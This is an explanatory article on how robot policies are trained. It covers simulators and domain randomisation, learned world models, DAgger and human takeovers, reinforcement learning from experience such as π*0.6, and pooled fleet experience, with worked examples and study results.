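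Retraining a large model several times is expensive, but Figure has already trained four versions of its model to measure the effect of more data. A cheaper alternative is to wait until data collection has ended, then have outsiders design an appliance with a mechanism that no existing product uses and keep it secret until the robot has to open it.

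## Training in simulators and learned world models

Recordings contain only what somebody did in front of a camera. A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it move and draws the images the robot's cameras would record. It can simulate any kitchen an engineer can describe, including one where a glass lies on its side near the edge of the table, and the robot can knock that glass off a million times without breaking anything. The practice is useful only if the simulated glasses roll, slip and look enough like real ones.

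In one 2026 study, a policy trained only in a crude simulator nearly always failed on a real robot arm. Simulation helped much more when training also included a few dozen real demonstrations. Another group reports success with simulators that closely copy a real scene. A newer approach replaces the hand-built simulator with a neural network that predicts video, but that network is also subject to distribution shift.

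### Parallel robots and free resets

Figure trained System 0, the balance controller in its Helix 02 model, in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. If each ran in real time, an hour of training would provide about 23 years of practice, and six months would provide the 100,000 years in Goldberg's estimate.

A simulator puts every dish back instantly after each attempt. It can also start an attempt from any state, including a half-failed one, for example with the gripper already too far along a plate's rim.

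Robots in simulators usually learn by reinforcement learning. A program gives each attempt $\tau$ a reward $R(\tau)$, such as 1 for a cleared table and 0 otherwise, and training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. The policy trains on the states it reaches itself, which removes the cause of compounding error in behaviour cloning. However, the simulator still differs from the owner's kitchen, so the policy trains under $d_{\pi,\,\text{simulator}}$ but runs under $d_{\pi,\,\text{new kitchen}}$.

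### What simulators get wrong

The lecture notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* define the sim-to-real gap as a mismatch between two rules for the next state. In the notation used here, they are

$$s_{t+1}^{\text{sim}} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t, e) \quad\text{and}\quad s_{t+1}^{\text{real}} = f_{\text{real}}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $e$ stands for the simulator's settings, such as the mass of each object. If some value of $e$ made the two rules agree everywhere, engineers could close this gap by finding it. Usually no value does, because the simulator's equations leave out some of the physics. Simulated camera images also differ from real ones, which adds a gap in the observations.

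Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, describe the simplifications in their simulator. It treats every object as rigid and uses simpler convex shapes in place of the objects' true shapes for collisions. It also leaves out some small contacts and variations in friction, and the team did not try to match the real textures and lighting.

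The motors needed calibration too. The team replayed one teleoperated movement in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the hand stayed within about 2 cm of its real path. That may be accurate enough to push a cube, but not to grip a plate. In *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, O'Shei (2026) also mentions backlash (the play between a motor's gears) and sensor noise.

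### Domain randomisation

Engineers who don't know the right settings can train the policy on many different ones. Domain randomisation draws the settings afresh for each attempt from a distribution $p(e)$ and looks for the policy with the best average reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, e)}\left[R(\tau)\right].$$

The simulator settings varied during training can include masses, friction, motor strength, camera position and colours. If training covers a wide enough range, the real kitchen may fall within it.

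An invented example shows how the choice of range matters. Suppose the robot carries a plate on a tray. The plate stays in place if the tray's acceleration is at most $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Moving the tray 50 cm, speeding up for half the distance and braking for the rest, takes $2\sqrt{0.5/a}$ seconds at acceleration $a$. The reward is 1 if the plate stays in place, minus 0.05 for every second. The policy can't sense friction, so it has to use the same acceleration for every tray. The best choice for both ranges in the table is the fastest one that is safe on the most slippery tray:

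| Friction range in training | Best acceleration | Time for 50 cm | Dry tray, μ = 0.4 | Wet tray, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 g | 0.8 s | Plate stays | Plate slides |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.05 g | 2.0 s | Plate stays | Plate stays |

The dry tray is inside both ranges, and both policies carry it safely. The wet tray is outside the narrow range, so the policy trained on that range loses the plate every time. The policy trained on the wide range is overcautious and takes two and a half times as long, even in a home where every tray is dry.

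Because the objective is an average, a very wide range can also produce a policy that fails in extreme cases. If friction went down to 0.005, the best policy would let the plate slide on the most slippery 5% of trays, because protecting those plates would slow every other trip too much.

A policy can also fail in a real kitchen whose settings fall within the simulated range. If settings like the real ones make up a share $p$ of the simulated attempts, and the policy fails in a fraction $\delta$ of all simulated attempts, its failure rate with those settings is at most $\delta/p$. If ten settings vary independently and each is equally likely to fall in the high or low half of its range, any one combination of halves makes up 1 in 1,024 attempts. A policy that fails in 1% of simulated attempts could therefore fail every time in that combination.

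The tray policy could be less cautious if it could estimate the friction. Slides from a 2026 course at Stanford describe how walking robots learn to do this. A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning, with access to information that only the simulator has, such as friction, terrain and outside disturbances. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent joint angles and motion-sensor readings. A slipping foot changes those readings, so the student can adapt its steps without measuring friction directly.

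### Why walking came before handling objects

Figure's System 0 performs a task that suits simulation. It is a small network, with 10 million weights, that receives the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. It receives no images, so differences between simulated and real pictures can't affect it. Figure trained it to track recorded human movements, and so did not have to design separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. Figure says that randomised training in simulation let the controller transfer directly to real robots.

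Most of what keeps a robot upright is also easier to model than a table full of dishes. The manufacturer can measure the robot's body, which is the same in every home. A few numbers describe most floors, and a foot can usually land a centimetre off without the robot falling. Transferring what a robot learns in simulation to the real world can still take work. In an account published by The Robot Report, Agility Robotics says that its walking robot Digit showed "some weird behaviors" after the company began training it in an Nvidia simulator.

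Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, also cites walking as a success for simulation. In 2025, Figure generated years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours, and the resulting policy worked on a real robot without changes. Lee adds that training in simulation works less well for many other tasks.

Handling objects is harder because every object has its own shape, weight and friction, and a few millimetres can decide whether a grasp holds. According to *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), researchers were already using simulation heavily for five-fingered hands as well as four-legged robots. They had some early successes in handling objects, but the last centimetre before contact is still a problem.

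Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, tested a pick-and-lift policy trained in a rigid-body simulator with domain randomisation. When the real table was 6 mm higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. A gripper that gives way under pressure raised the lift rate to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7% without further training, so the hardware made up for some of the remaining error. The percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper, which leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

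### Rebuilding real scenes

Developers can also copy the place where the robot will work instead of randomising widely. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system for this, which the company calls real-to-sim-to-real. The system records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, then rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. Running the same commands in the simulation and on the real robot shows whether the objects move in the same way. The system then varies features of the simulated scene, such as the clutter, the physics and the camera's viewpoint.

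World Labs trained policies entirely in these simulations and ran them on real robots. One policy used two arms to route a power cord around a refrigerator. Others plugged and unplugged cables, moved test tubes, and picked single markers or pencils out of a pile. Each policy ran for an hour without human intervention. Simulators usually model cables and tight fits badly, so this is the best current example of simulation working for handling objects.

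These results are hard to generalise from because World Labs reports one-hour runs instead of success rates over many scenes. If an attempt took a minute, an hour without failure would mean 60 successes in a row, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The company says it used no real-world data to train the policies, but rebuilding each scene required real recordings. The tests therefore don't show how the robots would perform in places nobody had rebuilt.

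A rebuilt scene can also help a company choose between policies. World Labs tested versions of several policies that passed a cube from one robot hand to the other. Each version had 2,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones, half of them with the cube outside the area used in training. The policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, both inside and outside that area.

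### Mixing simulated and real data

A less accurate simulator can still be useful if real demonstrations keep the policy adapted to real images and movements. Shi and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm on four tasks: putting an object in a bowl, pushing the cube named in the instruction, opening a drawer and closing one. They recorded 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task, then used software to generate 1,000 successful simulated demonstrations of each task from these recordings.

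Their method has two stages. The first is supervised learning on a mixture of the two datasets, with a share $\alpha$ of simulated examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{sim}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}).$$

In the second, the policy practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning, while an extra term penalises it for moving away from the real demonstrations:

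$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}).$$

Without the extra term, the policy could become very good in the simulator and forget how to respond to real images. The team compared success rates on the real arm for two models, π0.5 and OpenVLA:

| Training | OpenVLA, four tasks | π0.5, four tasks | π0.5, object in bowl | π0.5, opening a drawer |
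|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 9% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40% | 46% | 69% | 10% |
| Both, then practice in the simulator | 64% | 66% | 81% | 65% |

The drawer result comes from only 20 attempts per method, and the team trained only one version of each policy. But practice in the simulator did better on all four tasks with both models.

The team then tested π0.5 on the bowl task under two changes. In one test, bowls and gloves replaced the toy fruit and vegetables used in the real demonstrations. In the other, the arm started 5 cm from its usual position with its hand turned by 30 degrees. The policy trained only on real demonstrations did much worse under both changes. Adding simulated demonstrations made it more robust, and practice in the simulator gave the highest success and the smallest drop in both tests. The starting-pose result is encouraging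 because unusual starting poses were one of the most damaging changes on the simulated benchmarks, but the test was small, with four objects and five altered poses.

More varied images do not explain the improvement. When the team removed all real demonstrations from both stages, π0.5 put the object in the bowl in 6.3% of attempts. Training in simulation with 21 tabletop textures and 21 backgrounds, in any combination, gave a success rate of 10.9%. Using a video model to change the appearance of the real demonstrations gave 67.2%, compared with 81.3% for the full method.

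For the drawer task, the team trained another policy on the real demonstrations and on recordings of a policy that had already practised in the simulator. This new policy succeeded in 20% of attempts, against 65% for the policy that did its own practising, so the quality of the simulated examples does not explain the gain from practice either. The result fits the theory of compounding error, since a policy that practises gets feedback on its own mistakes.

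The method also saves human time. Setting up the simulator for all four tasks took about one working day, while recording 200 real demonstrations of the drawer task took about two days. With 20 real demonstrations, the full method did better than training on 200 real demonstrations alone. It also needed about 11 hours of unattended computing.

Performance improved less on tasks that require precise contact. When the robot had to insert a 2 cm square peg into a 2.25 cm hole, practice in the simulator raised its success rate from 32.5% to 42.5%.

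### World models that learn from video

Hou, Li and colleagues, in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define world models as "predictive representations of how environments evolve under actions". For a robot with a camera, this usually means a neural network that estimates

$$\hat p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t),$$

the probability of the next image given the current image and the robot's action. Nobody has to model each plate or measure its friction, because the network learns from recordings of real robots.

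*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun et al., 2026) used such a network as a practice environment. Each imagined attempt starts from one image and an instruction. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges from the images whether the robot completed the task, and the attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure.

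The policy makes eight attempts from each starting image. If attempt $k$ has reward $r_k$, its advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5. Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, the attempts don't show which actions were better, so the software discards them.

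Sharma and colleagues compared this with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a simulator modelled on the same kind of real robot. An automated test station ran each policy 50 times per task on real hardware:

| Task | Supervised learning | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Closing a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
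| Putting an aubergine in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The policy trained in the world model did better on three of the four tasks, even though only the SIMPLER policy had trained on copies of the test set-ups. But the rewards also differed, because the starting policy succeeded so rarely in SIMPLER that the team had to give credit for partial progress there. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that predicted video is generally a better practice environment than a rebuilt scene.

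A world model also makes it easy to add variety. The team used an image editor to put distracting objects into the starting images and wrote new instructions for objects already in view. Both changes raised success rates, but only in tests inside the world model.

The team also let the policy practise from the opening images of the four real test tasks before running it on the robot. This raised its success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but generally made it worse at the other tasks.

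### When the policy leaves the world model's data

Like a policy, a world model is less reliable in situations missing from its training recordings. If nobody recorded a gripper pushing down on the edge of a bowl, the model may predict wrongly whether the bowl will tip. Each new prediction also starts from the image the model has just generated, so its errors compound, as a policy's do. If each prediction has a 2% chance of a serious error, a run of five has a 90% chance of containing none, but a run of 40 has only a 45% chance.

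Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores well. For example, one grasp might work 60% of the time in reality and another only 10%, but in the model's predictions the second works 90% of the time because the fingers pass through the plate. Training will then favour the second grasp. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit such "hallucinated physics" and call for rigorous safety checks before anyone uses them where failures could be dangerous.

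One solution is to keep updating the world model. Sharma and colleagues recorded about 100 of the policy's real attempts per task and trained their model further on them. Because the policy made these attempts itself, the recordings covered the states it actually reaches. After more practice in the updated model, the policy closed the real drawer in 95% of attempts. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a starting image far from all the model's training data remains a problem.

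*WISE* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) limits how much the policy relies on predictions. A small network detects when the robot is interacting with an object, and the policy proposes several action chunks for each of these moments. The world model predicts a short stretch of what would follow each chunk, and another network scores the progress. WISE runs the prediction and scoring twice for every chunk and discards the whole comparison if the two sets of scores disagree too much. Training adjusts only the action chosen from the real image, so the policy never learns to act on a predicted image.

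Using the world model more often did not help in three simulated tasks. Using it at 138 moments took 11.5 hours of GPU time and led to 60% success, while using it at 28 selected moments took 2.6 hours and led to 68%. Using it at 28 random moments led to 59%.

On a real robot, the method raised π0.5's average success over four tasks from 61% to 78% in ordinary conditions. With changes to the scene's geometry, lighting, distracting objects or instructions, the average rose from 50% to 71%. The published rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per task and condition, so the overall improvement is more certain than the gain on any one task.

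Comparing two of a world model's predictions for the same option reveals random errors but not consistent ones. If the robot's fingers pass through a plate in both predictions, the scores agree and the error goes undetected. A penalty for uncertain predictions, like MILO's, helps only if the model's error is estimated well, which is hardest to do far from the training data.

*Simulation Distillation* describes a method that pretrains a world model in a simulator, where the data can include many kinds of situation. On the real robot, the method updates only the part of the model that predicts how actions change the state. The parts that recognise the situation and estimate progress stay fixed, so the robot needs to learn much less from real experience.

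### Vedder's case for simulators and the case against

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models. Those models first learned to imitate text, which left them with faults such as confident guessing and treating their own earlier mistakes as evidence. Vedder credits reinforcement learning with removing most of these faults, because it rewards a correct final answer instead of a plausible next word.

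Robot policies today mostly learn by imitation, and Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct them by hand on every new task. Vedder's proposed solution is large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in traditional simulators that recreate real scenes.

Evidence from imitation learning supports part of this argument. Cowling found that an arm can fail to start moving. Reinforcement learning would discourage this, since an arm that never moves earns no reward. Shi and colleagues' drawer test also shows that practice can teach a policy something that more examples do not.

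The comparison with language models is weaker for simulators. A model that practises mathematics can use the same proof checker in training and in deployment, so there is no gap between the two, but a simulated plate only approximates a real one. Lee uses this difference to explain why AI has advanced faster in programming and mathematics than in many other kinds of work.

It is also unclear whether traditional simulators will beat learned world models. A traditional simulator's fixed rules still apply in situations nobody has recorded, and it can check exactly whether the plate reached the tub. World Labs' results suggest that a carefully rebuilt simulator can work even for cables. But Sharma and colleagues got better results from a learned model than from a rebuilt simulator on most of their tasks.

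Building simulators is also labour-intensive because they must capture the properties that decide whether a task succeeds, as Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models*. AI may reduce this work. O'Shei describes research in which coding agents set up simulated tasks and write the reward functions without demonstrations. The objection is that the policy then learns to satisfy the assumptions in the agents' code, so engineers still have to test it on real hardware.

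Simulators share a limit with collecting data one factor at a time, however cheap they become. A simulated kitchen will contain a child reaching for a glass only if a person or an agent adds one. A world model has the same limit if no child appears in the recordings it was trained on.

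## Learning from corrections and experience after deployment

More varied demonstrations, borrowed video and simulated kitchens all require the company to guess which states its robot will meet. The company can instead put the robot to work, record the states it reaches and train on those. If the new household stacks its plates, stacked plates appear in the data within a day, about as often as they occur in that house. The training distribution then moves towards $d_{\pi,\,\text{new kitchen}}$, the one that matters to the owner.

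Training robots on their own attempts works well for tasks they already succeed at fairly often. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes groups of up to 96 robots that cut their average failure rate on five tasks from 19% to 2.7% this way. The approach does much less for rare events, and it can't prevent the first failure of each kind.

### The DAgger algorithm

The classic version is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It needs an expert, $\pi^*$, who can name the right action in any state. The algorithm runs as follows:

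1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, control the robot with the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each decision, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learned policy acts otherwise.
3. Record every state the robot visits.
4. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states, and store the pairs $(s, \pi^*(s))$.
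5. Add the pairs to $\mathcal{D}$, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $\mathcal{D}$ by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, the expert controls the robot throughout the first round, and the robot acts on its own in later rounds. Its behaviour then determines which states enter the dataset, and the expert supplies the correct actions for them. If the robot keeps tilting plates, the dataset gains many examples of tilted plates and the right response to them.

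Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Extra laps driven by the human expert did not help, because they were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to get free.

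### The guarantee and its assumptions

If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of DAgger's policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

As before, $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the horizon. The error $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on all the states visited during the $N$ rounds. With $u = 5$, $T = 400$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$, the main term is two lost decisions, while the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for behaviour cloning is 160 at the same error rate.

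The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy, then finds out how large that policy's error is on the states it reaches. A learner that always picks the policy with the lowest error on all the earlier rounds has an average error at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, where $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly like $1/N$. The best of the $N$ policies is at least as good as their average, so in the simplest version of DAgger, apart from a small term for the expert's first round,

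$$\min_i\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

The left-hand side is the error in the states the robot itself visits, which behaviour cloning never measures. Multiplying it by $uT$ gives the cost, as in the earlier result on recoverability.

This result depends on several assumptions that limit how far it applies to a real robot. A single policy must be able to match the expert in all the visited states. If the expert can feel that a carton is full and the robot can't, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high however many rounds the company pays for. Mistakes must be recoverable, or the bound becomes quadratic again. The loss must also be strongly convex in the policy, which means it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This is true of the simple linear controllers in the game tests but not of neural networks, so the theorem's guarantee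 doesn't apply to current robot policies, although it can still serve as a guide.

The theorem also assumes unlimited attempts in each round. With only a few per round, the general analysis requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds, or 4 million in the example above. The kart needed 15 rounds, so this bound is far too pessimistic.

Getting labels from the expert is the biggest obstacle on a physical robot. In the racing game, a label is one number, the steering angle. For a robot with two arms, it is a set of joint angles, and two minutes of table clearing contain 240 to 400 decisions, each covering dozens of commands. A person can't work out the right joint angles from a photograph. The expert could move the controls while the policy drives, but the arms wouldn't respond, and people guide their movements by watching the effect of the last one. Because the policy stays in control, nobody stops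 the robot when it is about to drop a plate.

### Taking over from the robot

Most teams therefore use human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong. The recorded takeover becomes new training data. The person labels far fewer states than standard DAgger requires, and does so by operating the robot normally.

Collecting expert labels only when a person intervenes loses some of the method's theoretical support, because states where nobody intervened get no label and the data depends on when the person noticed the problem. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) warn in *π∗0.6* that a takeover disrupts the robot's movement, that even experts' interventions vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle aspects of behavior such as overall speed.

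Switching control from the robot to an operator can also contaminate the data. If the robot's fingers are closed around a marker while the operator's hand is open, copying the operator at once makes the robot drop the marker, and the recording begins with a hand movement that serves no purpose. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, addressed this on a robot whose two hands have 20 joints each. Their software keeps a record of the last five seconds, and the operator picks a moment before the error for the robot to return to. A display helps the operator match the robot's pose. The hand then moves over two seconds from its last command to the operator's, while the dataset stores only the operator's actions.

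Moving the robot back to an earlier pose doesn't put the objects back where they were. Zhu and colleagues skipped corrections for turning a marker within one hand because they could not restore the marker's position. A plate that has slid would pose the same problem.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) avoids the switch by having the person gently push the arm while the policy keeps running. An additional policy learns both the change in movement and the force. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes other ways to save human effort, such as IntervenGen, which generates many corrective recordings from a few real ones.

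### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

Corrections should be more useful than demonstrations because they concentrate on the states where the policy fails. If a bad grip occurs in 20% of the robot's attempts but in only 1% of a skilled operator's, a hundred more demonstrations will contain about one recovery from a bad grip, while a hundred supervised attempts will contain about 20.

Zhu and colleagues compared corrections with additional demonstrations. They began with 200 demonstrations per task, then added one or the other up to the same total of 250 or 300 episodes. Corrections gave better results on all four tasks. On three of them (picking up a marker, taking off its cap and writing a word), the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with corrections alone, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%. The lighting and starting positions stayed within the range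 of the training data, so the result concerns the robot's own errors, not new surroundings.

The way a person corrects a robot also affects how well it learns. In *RaC* (2025), the operator first returns the robot to the kind of state it has succeeded from before, then demonstrates the step correctly, and the policy learns both parts. On hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box, this method achieved higher success rates with less data than either full demonstrations or ordinary takeovers.

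Corrections do not replace demonstrations. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports on a robot that folds a cardboard box. The pretrained model never succeeded, so the team recorded ten hours of demonstrations under stricter instructions, then added rounds of supervised attempts lasting 1 to 1.5 hours each. Training only on the corrections from these attempts made the policy worse. The demonstrations came from robots inside cages and the corrections from robots outside them, so the policy could learn false associations between the background and the right behaviour.

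### Practice with rewards: π∗0.6

Reinforcement learning can also use attempts in which nobody intervened. Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, from November 2025, learns from demonstrations, human takeovers and unassisted attempts through a method called RECAP.

A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the software turns that into rewards:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

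where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. In a successful attempt, the rewards still to come add up to minus the number of steps left. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction.

The value function helps to find the mistake behind a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's summary of the work, gives the example of an espresso robot that can't insert the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. The real mistake was often the angle at which it picked the thing up, many steps earlier. RECAP scores each action by its advantage, the change in expected outcome over the next $n$ steps:

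$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1} r_k + V(o_{t+n}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose that before a grasp, the value function predicts the task will take 300 more steps. If it predicts 230 more after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, so the grasp saved 20 steps. If the angle of the grasp is wrong and the new prediction is 320, the advantage is −70, even though nothing has visibly failed yet.

The policy update is ordinary supervised learning with an extra text input. Each recorded action is labeled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. Human corrections are always labeled positive. The model trains on all the data, and the robot then runs with the positive label as input.

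Bayes' rule shows why this improves on the recordings. If $I$ stands for a positive label,

$$\pi(a \mid I, o) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)\;p(I \mid a, o)}{p(I \mid o)}.$$

Suppose 60% of the recorded grasps are good and 40% are bad, and that 90% of the good grasps and 15% of the bad ones are labeled positive. When given the positive label, the policy chooses a good grasp with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06), or 90%. Repeating the cycle can raise this further, but the method only works if some of the recordings contain a good grasp.

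Amin and colleagues tested the method on four main tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Effect of learning from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour after two rounds |
| Folding a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
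| Assembling a box | 600 seconds | Successes per hour doubled after two rounds |

Success rates ended above 90% on most of these tasks, but not on the button-up shirt. For the T-shirts and shorts, the robots collected 300 attempts per round without human corrections. Each round for the boxes used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human takeovers, and successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose. In a separate test that required the collar to face up, two rounds of 600 unassisted attempts raised the success rate to 97%.

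None of the comparison models received extra demonstrations in place of the practice, so the tests don't show how much the same number of hours of teleoperation would have achieved. Still, the robots became reliable enough for real work. One made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* described a much faster method for the hardest part of a task. The large model stays fixed while a small network on the robot learns to adjust the large model's actions, with hundreds of updates per second. Plugging in an Ethernet cable took a median of 228 time steps for the original model, 146 for human operators, and 66 for the new method after 15 minutes of practice data. The other tasks were driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie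 and plugging in a power cord.

### Adapting without retraining

All these methods change the policy's weights, which takes at least minutes and usually days. A robot that picks up an unexpectedly heavy jug has to adapt within a second. It can do this if the policy receives recent history as well as the current image, and chooses actions from $\pi(a_t \mid o_{t-k:t},\, a_{t-k:t-1})$. Past commands and their results together provide information about the dynamics that no single image contains.

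In the milk carton example, suppose one carton in ten is full, and the arm sags by more than 3 mm when it starts to lift 95% of full cartons and 5% of empty ones. One such reading raises the probability that the carton is full from 10% to 68%, and a second independent one raises it to 98%. A network doesn't calculate this explicitly, but it can learn an equivalent rule if its training data contained cartons of different weights and the right response to each. The walking robots learned this kind of rule in simulation, using their joint readings to adjust to friction.

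A robot's history helps its policy recognise only the kinds of dynamics that varied in training, and it includes only what the robot has already sensed. The robot can sense a carton's weight before anything goes wrong, but it can't detect that a table is slippery until the first plate slides.

GEN-1.5, which Generalist released in August 2026, learns a new task from one recording placed in its memory. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, that memory holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. An operator inserts a recording of the task, 3 to 12 seconds long, and the robot attempts the task at once, with no change to the model's weights.

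Generalist tested ten short tasks, such as opening a zip, unscrewing a jar and taking money out of a wallet:

| What the model received | Average success | Average failure |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration in its memory | 59% | 41% |
| About 50 demonstrations (5 minutes) and ten small weight updates | 83% | 17% |

These rates are too low for a longer chore. If clearing a table took ten such steps and the robot never recovered from a mistake, it would finish 0.5% of the time with single demonstrations and 16% with the updates. Generalist AI also describes skills learned from one demonstration as more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning.

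The demonstration probably selects movements the model has already learned. The ten updates changed its weights by less than 0.15%, which Generalist compares to reminding the model of something it nearly knew. According to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, was cautiously optimistic but pointed out that success depends on how far the new task is from the pretraining data.

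Even so, one short demonstration in the family's kitchen could settle a case like the composted napkins, something that more data from the training kitchens can't do.

### Good enough to practise

A robot has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes. If it clears the table once in 100 attempts, 600 attempts provide about six good examples, and the failures rarely show what would have worked. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore very little and find new solutions mainly through randomness in the policy and human takeovers. Reinforcement learning on real robots has so far mostly made existing skills faster and more reliable.

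Practice also takes time and can break dishes. The 15 minutes of data on the Ethernet cable took two hours to collect, because of resets and other overhead. If a robot clearing tables dropped a dish in 2% of attempts, it would drop about 19 dishes in 960 attempts, the number in one round of box assembly. People in a household already reset the task by laying the table three times a day, but somebody still has to tell the robot whether it succeeded.

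One option is to let the failures happen in a simulated copy of the scene. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) does this because finding where a policy fails takes more trials than physical robots can provide. However, simulation brings back the sim-to-real gap. Another option is to begin with supervised work in a place where mistakes do little harm, as most of the fleet experiments effectively do.

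### Rare events and pooled experience

A robot that clears three tables a day meets a one-in-10,000 situation about once in nine years, which is too rarely to learn from its own experience. The fleet of 1,000 robots from the earlier example meets it about 110 times a year. If the robots handle it correctly in one case out of ten, the company gets about 11 good examples a year to train on, plus any corrections. The fleet would meet a one-in-10-million situation only about once in nine years.

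*Learning from Fleet Experience* is the largest test so far of pooling experience from many robots. Fine-tuning on demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3% on five tasks, and learning from human takeovers across the robots raised it to 81.0%. The robots then practised without further corrections, while people only marked the outcomes and reset the scenes.

The method, FERT, copies actions from successful attempts and uses failures to decide which of those actions to practise. After a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the attempt ended. It searches successful attempts from the whole fleet for moments with similar images and joint angles, and typically selects the ten closest matches. The policy then trains on those matches more often, so a robot that fumbles a screw can learn from another that handled it well.

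| Task | Robots | Failures before practice | Failures after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

Each figure comes from 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data. The difference for flowers is one failure, but the others are far too large to be due to chance. The trained policies' success rate was also, on average, 16.7 percentage points higher than that of six human operators who teleoperated the same robots.

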